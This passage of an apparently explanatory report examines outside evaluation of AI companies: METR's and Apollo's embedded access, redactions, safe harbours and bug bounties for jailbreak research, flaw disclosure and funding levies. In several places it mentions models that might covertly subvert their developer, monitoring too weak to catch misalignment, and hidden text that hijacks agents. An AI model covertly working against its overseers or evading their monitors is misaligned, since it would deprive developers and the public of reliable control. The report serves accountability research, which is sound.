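| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice. METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals, to help monitor and correct training |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in the words of Amodei's pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
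| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them | Selected models, training records and tests, which differ by assessor |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo plans two reports. Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |
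| Redaction | Categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential or non-public information; Apollo and Transluce may say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Disputes and ending | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified; Gyges argues that Anthropic could remove METR at will | Transluce can take a dispute to a board committee, but OpenAI decides whether to grant more access |

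The agreements differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule gives employees good reason not to try reporting problems to Apollo in confidence.

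The rules on quoting staff add another obstacle. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and gives it some reason to answer, since a refusal will look bad. But without the company's help, an outsider would find it difficult to prove that a system was off.

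A small number of interviews can miss something that only a few people know. If 1 in 100 employees knew about a problem, 15 interviews with staff chosen at random would have only a 14% chance of including one who did (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Evaluators do better by choosing people whose work is relevant, but they still have to know whom to choose, so it helps if employees can come to them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees point out evaluators' blind spots. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they would see staff discussing problems.

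OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. A limited first phase is reasonable, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend as a temporary measure. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the case for embedding rested largely on concern about models that companies use before release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers but the released models did not, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee, but not the public. OpenAI could limit the ban to technical details about the unreleased model and let Transluce report publicly that the model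 misbehaved.

The narrow scope has some advantages. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Evaluators often complain that companies make no clear claims for them to test, and these are clear enough to be shown false. METR can also set its own priorities, but only within the one training run that OpenAI has already agreed to let it study. A team with an employee's access could follow a suspicious result into other projects.

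### The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI also fired three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR investigated that attack, so it was probably one of the two.

After OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if the auditors really have employee-level access and are not hired for one specific job. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on such assurances, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

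These statements are compatible because a company can show outsiders very sensitive material and still choose everything they see. NPR gives no reason for the dismissals, and its report does not show that OpenAI fired anyone for talking to METR or another evaluator. Still, employees who don't know why a colleague in that job was dismissed may become more careful about what they tell the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this effect by promising in writing not to punish staff for speaking honestly to evaluators.

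### What METR found at Anthropic

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before the October agreement. METR (2026) assessed a section of the February report about the danger of AI automating research, and published its original review, an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and an explanation of how the two differed. Readers could see METR's initial assessment, which they could not do when OpenAI asked METR to remove its comparison with a draft.

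On October 20, METR reviewed another Anthropic claim, that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what the company intends. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed, as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

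This last finding illustrates what confidential access adds. A reader with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way of knowing it. Without publishing the examples, METR could tell readers that the public evidence was too favorable, though they have to trust METR about what the examples showed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors may develop dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them. METR's team was at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, and its combined effort was equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time posts. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's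 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale.

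| Measurement | Rate since October 2025, compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making almost two years of its previous progress in one year. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or that its models are less tuned to these tests than its rivals' are. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the rate did double, that guess would attribute an increase of about 0.8 times the old rate to AI and about 0.2 times to other causes.

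Access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August the company's public report said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but obscured how close that estimate was to two.

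### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Even describing some of this evidence clearly would have revealed sensitive information. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

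The gaps are serious because much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as the accuracy of its reporting, and another competent evaluator might have judged the evidence differently.

Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since details of how a company doubled its rate of progress would be valuable to its competitors, and anyone who fears rapid progress would not want them to spread. METR has also been a target for attackers, who in 2026 stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

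Keeping information from competitors does not explain why nobody else can check the evidence in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the United Kingdom and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

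A second evaluator could read the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules, since a parliamentary committee may not be the right body to keep technical secrets. It could then say whether it reached the same conclusion, without publishing anything that would help a competitor. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has one useful provision of this sort, which sends the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This protects against executives who want to hide a finding from their own board, though it gives outsiders no second opinion.

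The November assessment also seems to have had looser redaction rules than those Anthropic announced in October. The October terms limit redactions to narrow, predefined categories, whereas METR wrote in November that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The assessment began in August, before the new terms, which may explain the difference. Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, and "information about model architecture", for example, could mean one secret design choice or almost everything about how a model works. METR's next assessment should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

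### How the agreements compare with the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, less than a week after Altman's pledge. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or other groups that hope to do this kind of evaluation, so the letter partly reflects what evaluators want from the companies that host them. It sets five minimum conditions, and neither company fully meets them.

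Evaluators must first be meaningfully independent of the company they evaluate. They need full editorial control, and they should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The company must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or tie any reward to their findings. METR and Transluce come close, since neither takes payment, although redaction limits their editorial control. Goodfire is harder to call independent because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but OpenAI's interest in buying it is still a conflict that Goodfire should disclose.

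A similar question applies to Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic chose in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which will attack models, test safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Readers can't tell whether the two companies do "other significant commercial business" without knowing how much of that AI comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

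The letter's next condition is that several organisations with different expertise take part and are free to report disagreements with each other and with the company. Both companies have chosen more than one evaluator, but OpenAI's four assessors have separate tasks, so they will rarely check each other's conclusions. Readers would learn more from a disagreement between METR and Apollo about the same training run than from two reports on different subjects. OpenAI's first phase also focuses on alignment and safeguards, so it leaves out other risks, such as harm to users' mental health.

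On transparency, the signatories want evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. They accept only temporary redactions that protect critical interests such as intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's October categories appear closer to this than the right it exercised in November. OpenAI does better on board access, because Transluce can raise concerns directly with the committee, but OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models conflicts with the transparency condition.

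OpenAI also wants time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published. This is one of seven principles that the company published in September, as described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing at once would help attackers. It makes much less sense for a finding that the company has broken one of its own safety commitments, because publishing that would endanger nobody and a delay would mainly protect the company's reputation.

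Evaluators also need protection from retaliation for choosing a reasonable method or reaching an unflattering conclusion. The letter mentions lawsuits and loss of funding. Outside donors partly protect METR from losing funding, but a company can also retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back. METR's right to criticise redactions and Transluce's right to complain to the board committee would not prevent that.

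The last condition is access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, by which the signatories mean the senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments. This access includes candid one-on-one conversations. Anthropic's stated terms nearly match this wording, but OpenAI's do not, and the clearest difference is OpenAI's approved list for staff conversations. Anthropic's agreement is therefore better for learning what goes on inside the company, but METR's experience in November shows that an evaluator can learn a great deal and still be unable to show readers most of it.

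### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, even with better access. The most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's managers may also have friends in Anthropic's management, so moving one evaluator to another project would not solve the problem.

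Friendship can affect an evaluation without anyone lying. An evaluator may accept a friend's explanation sooner or phrase a criticism more gently. METR has responded mainly by disclosing the ties and publishing its criticisms anyway. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate while METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, which suggests the arrangement is not only for show. But readers cannot tell from published criticism how much METR decided not to publish, and METR admitted in May that relationships had influenced such decisions. An evaluator from outside this social circle could repeat a sample of METR's work, and any consistent difference between their findings would be informative.

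Gyges also argues that METR is too small. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, which was enough to answer one question about one company, with considerable uncertainty. A team of that size could not monitor everything Anthropic does. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, raised over six months, and Anthropic's spending with Accenture may add more evaluators. Hiring will help with the workload, but people with the right skills often come from the same small community.

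Gyges objects that METR accepts free use of companies' models and has indirect financial links to Anthropic's investors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for this work but receives access to models and free use of them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it, an objection that neither organization can answer. Anthropic has made real concessions by giving up its right to block publication and saying that outside evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for safety, but METR still has no right to stay. A reader who commented on METR's May report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's published work depends heavily on cooperation. It did 12 of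 the 15 model evaluations it has published since 2023 in partnership with the developer, and the other three all concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR has not always wanted that role. In an older forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. If METR's role is that modest, much of Gyges' criticism applies to Amodei rather than METR. METR can be independent enough to tell the public something Anthropic would not have said, as it did about the company's monitoring, without having any power to make Anthropic change course.

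Anthropic has acknowledged that the arrangement needs outside support, and EconoTimes reports that it intends to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could help embedded evaluators with funding, access and independence. If the proposal gave evaluators a right to stay after an unwelcome report, it would address the part of Gyges' argument that METR cannot resolve by itself.

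## Who protects and pays outside evaluators?

An embedded evaluator at least has an agreement with the company. Most other outsiders have only the terms they accepted when they opened an account, and those terms often forbid the tests they want to run. These evaluators also need money for their time and computing, and the easiest source is often the company whose product they are testing.

### The legal risk of uninvited testing

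*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers. A developer's usage policy bans activities such as generating hate speech or getting around safety filters. Anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or sue. But to test whether a chatbot will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask it for some, and so looks like any other user breaking the policy.

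The most likely penalty for outside evaluators is an account ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. He repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, so returning cost hundreds of dollars. A ban can also end a researcher's other work with the same model. Some researchers therefore choose less sensitive subjects or share their findings only with close colleagues.

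Lawsuits are a rarer threat. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and a company might argue that a safety filter is such a lock. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

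American courts have narrowed the first of these laws. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination would not commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. That helps the workers' group that wants to send paired applications to the supermarket, although the site's owner could still ban the group or sue it for breach of contract. Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 for studies of bias in AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, mainly because it thought the obstacles to this research came from the companies' control of their platforms, which the exemption would not have changed.

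Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). For example, testing whether a chatbot favours men for promotion may not count as security research.

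### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. Longpre and colleagues divide it into a legal and a technical commitment. Under the legal commitment, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws, and would waive the terms that forbid their research. Under the technical commitment, it would not ban these researchers, and would restore any of their accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period.

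A company might reply that criminals would pose as researchers. Lawsuits can deal with this problem easily, because a court can judge afterwards what the person did, and someone who used a jailbreak for fraud would have no protection. Bans are harder, since a company often has to decide at once whether a person asking about nerve agents is a scientist. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vet researchers, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse.

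This would suit academics better than a teacher or a welfare claimant who finds a flaw by accident. If banned, the teacher or claimant would depend on an appeal, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that few developers had an adequate appeals process. Anthropic reports about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and about 1,700 reversals, roughly 3%. Many of the bans may have been justified, and the figures don't separate researchers from other users.

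### What protection exists in 2026

None of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the 2024 proposal. Companies have since added partial protections. In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own promises into the rules of their bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

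| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy (2022) | No federal charges for good-faith security research | Possibly research on bias or harmful answers; lawsuits and bans by companies |
| HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* | The adopting company will not sue, waives conflicting terms, and supports the researcher if someone else sues | Systems the company does not own or control; any explicit promise to restore a banned account |
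| Anthropic's security bounty (May 2026) | No legal action over good-faith research on security vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks and harmful answers; any outside judge of good faith, which Anthropic decides alone |
| OpenAI's bounty rules (July 2024 version) | Safe harbour for research on security and on model behaviour | Freedom to publish security flaws before OpenAI agrees, which it aims to do within 90 days |

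HackerOne's version comes closest to what the signatories wanted. Its customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, adds that a company should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith and cannot withdraw protection afterwards. But new customers get HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default and have to choose the AI version. The AI version also covers only a company's own systems, so if the seller of the hiring tool adopted it, the workers' group would still have no promise from the developer of the underlying language model.

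Some countries protect security researchers by law. Since 2023, for example, Belgium has let people look for security vulnerabilities without permission if they report them promptly and follow certain rules. Such laws don't clearly cover someone who tests an AI system for bias or bad medical advice. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California adopt safe harbours for third-party evaluators.

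Bounties pay outside evaluators but can restrict what they publish. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI and Anthropic cover in private programmes. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a similar discovery, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed. Researchers who want to reveal only basic facts, such as how long the company took to fix a jailbreak, may have to give up the reward and work outside the programme with less protection.

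### How a report should travel

Suppose the workers' group finds that the hiring tool gives the same CV a lower score when the applicant left school in 1985 instead of 2005. The seller needs to know, and so do the supermarket, other employers who use the tool, and perhaps the developer of the language model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described the same uncertainty about whom to tell when a flaw is in a model that other companies build on. Carlini's own procedure was to write a paper and post it online.

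Software security has had a better procedure for about 30 years. The finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, adapt this procedure to systems that are expected to make some mistakes. A spam message that gets past a filter is not worth reporting unless it reveals a reliable way to get any message through. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a system's stated purpose and limits, so the developer must first publish that purpose and those limits in a document called a model card.

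The workers' report would name the tool, describe the flaw, attach the paired CVs with their scores, and explain which statement in the model card they contradict. The seller's team would check whether the examples support the complaint, then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It could ask for more data, or reject the report because the group had picked unusual CVs. The group could then appeal to an independent panel with access to the seller's confidential data. That access matters because the seller may claim that the tool shows no age gap across all applicants, and only the seller has the records to prove it. If the seller accepted the flaw, it would keep the examples and rerun them on later versions, since a repaired flaw can return.

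The definition gives developers a reason to write vague model cards, because they cannot break a promise about age that they never made. Cattell and colleagues partly deal with this by bringing any widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope, even if the developer never listed it. A minimum set of promises for each kind of product would help more, but someone other than the developer would have to write it.

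Reports also need to reach everyone affected. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre also led, calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaw, and a shared system for distributing reports. *FLARE-AI* is an attempt to build such a system. Its survey of 12 existing reporting systems found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. A researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models might have to fill in five forms.

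The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required fields and asks further questions only when relevant. It then suggests recipients, including developers, security agencies and public databases, and sends the report to those the user selects. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a complementary system in which recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about a particular Llama model. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to faster repairs, and sending reports widely increases the risk that a flaw leaks before it is repaired.

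Researchers usually give a company 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw, as those who made ChatGPT reveal its training data did with OpenAI. The workers' group should tell the supermarket at once but could reasonably publish much sooner, because nobody can exploit the hiring tool's age bias to harm others, and more applicants lose interviews each week the group waits.

### A right to data in the European Union

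Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data, so they don't depend entirely on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must supply the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

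The Commission's detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The data available under them includes, for example, information on how a platform personalises recommendations and the results of its tests of new features. A separate provision covers publicly visible platform data and is also open to researchers from non-profit groups. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to this public data. X's terms of service had barred eligible researchers from collecting it automatically.

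Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data about an AI system only if the system is part of a designated service, such as the algorithm that ranks posts on a social network or the AI summaries in a search engine. It can cover a chatbot if the Commission designates the chatbot or its search function. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million. Article 40 does not cover hospital software, hiring tools or welfare systems unless they belong to a designated platform, and it does not permit researchers to attack a model or inspect its internals.

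### Who pays, and who can punish

Legal protection does not pay anyone's salary. Each source of money also gives someone a way to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who could punish an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Money and access arrive together | Evaluators compete to please their client | The developer, by hiring someone else next time |
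| A pooled levy on developers | No developer picks its own evaluator | A single fund may control most of the work | The fund's administrator, or legislators who change the law |
| Government | Public purpose and, sometimes, legal powers | Priorities change with ministers | Ministers or legislators, by cutting the budget |
| Philanthropy | Freedom from contracts with developers | Unpredictable and often too small | Donors, by not renewing a grant |
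| Insurers or customers | They lose money if the product fails | They may ignore harm to people who are not their clients | The insurer or customer, by choosing a more lenient evaluator |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares developers paying their evaluators with banks paying credit rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk. METR and Transluce avoid this problem by taking no payment for their work inside AI companies, but they then need other funders.

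Government funding can influence what evaluators study even if no one suppresses their findings. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. A researcher there who wanted to test a welfare algorithm for discrimination would have needed another funder.

Insurers seem likely to support outside evaluators because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that insurers could charge less to companies that pass a credible evaluation. That would work only if the law made developers pay for the harm they caused, since otherwise they would have little to insure. Insurers would also find it difficult to price a failure that could affect many countries at once.

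Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a common fund to which each leading company would give about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked too long with one company. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could stop paying.

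### A compulsory levy, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy to pay for checks by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a separate body would designate as qualified to test AI systems against set criteria.

A law would first require developers to pay fees in advance. Each fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families a company has, how much they change and how complex they are to test. Smaller companies would pay less, and companies that deploy other firms' AI would contribute as the system expanded. An administrator that developers and IVOs had no role in governing would collect the fees, and a public body would approve its budget. The closest existing model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees.

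The administrator would then divide the money between five accounts:

- the evaluations themselves
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents
- grants for new methods, training and new evaluators
- public reports that combine the findings
- administration, security, audits and appeals

If the hiring tool needed an evaluation, IVOs would bid by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules would reject bidders without the necessary expertise or security before comparing prices. If several bidders were suitable, the committee could rotate the work among them. The seller could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a replacement.

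The administrator would pay the chosen IVO in stages, for example after it had collected the data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final report. To be paid, the IVO would need to have qualified staff, follow the approved plan and give reasons for any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The reserve could pay for another test when the first evaluation may have been wrong, for example if the IVO found no age bias but the workers' paired applications suggested otherwise. Published rules would determine when the money became available, and neither the seller nor the first IVO could veto its use.

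This design removes the developer's most direct way of punishing an evaluator, but it gives the administrator considerable power. An IVO that criticised the fund's rules might have few other clients. Kalkar and colleagues provide for annual audits and appeals, which would help, though independent grants would still be useful for work the committee did not want. Legislators could also weaken or abolish the system. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board on which the levy is modelled, although the measure did not survive in the Senate. The paper gives no fee rates, and some of its authors work for organisations that could benefit from more demand for evaluation.

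### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Even with a levy, evaluators would depend on developers to supply models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Their votes determine a ranking, which developers have used to advertise their models. The site also let developers test unreleased models privately.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could publish only the best variant's score, which is misleading because the votes vary randomly. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Fresh votes after release could correct that error, but the developer would still have learned what Arena's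 voters like. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed some of the paper's figures and said it had treated developers fairly. It argued that any developer could submit models for testing, and that one that submitted fewer had not been discriminated against. It had announced private testing in 2024, and it saw no point in publishing scores for models the public could not use. Some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site, so they had a stake in the dispute too.

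LMArena's reply shows that the rule was open to everyone, but not that the published scores were comparable. A company that can make 27 attempts is more likely to get a lucky score than one that makes a single attempt. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommended a public limit on the number of private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Both would have cost LMArena little money, though they might have annoyed the developers whose models attracted visitors. Such rules are more important now that LMArena has become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers.

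### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around the time of this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and some said they were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

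Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used them to guide o3's development and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version.

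No public evidence contradicts McAleese, but outsiders could not check the claim, and a verbal promise is weak protection for a benchmark. Epoch therefore arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's willingness to publish a much lower score for its funder's model suggests that the funding had not stopped it from reporting unfavorable results. However, mathematicians who objected to working for OpenAI could not take their problems back.

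## Who decides which evaluators are competent and independent?

In most places, anyone can go into business as an AI evaluator. Doctors need a licence and financial auditors belong to a regulated profession, but usually no authority checks whether the person auditing a hiring tool understands statistics or owns shares in the company that sells it. Somebody would have to decide which evaluators could be paid from a levy or protected by a safe harbour. New York City made audits compulsory without settling who decides which evaluators qualify. Evaluators have since written a standard for themselves, and several American states have begun to designate or register them.

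### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. Under the law, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

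The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs, and the tool selects 60 of the women and 100 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 50%. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group:

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Federal hiring guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has met its duty to audit and can keep using the tool. The employer may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

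An auditor needs little skill to do the arithmetic but more to choose the data. The city's rules let the auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and combining them can hide a problem at one employer.

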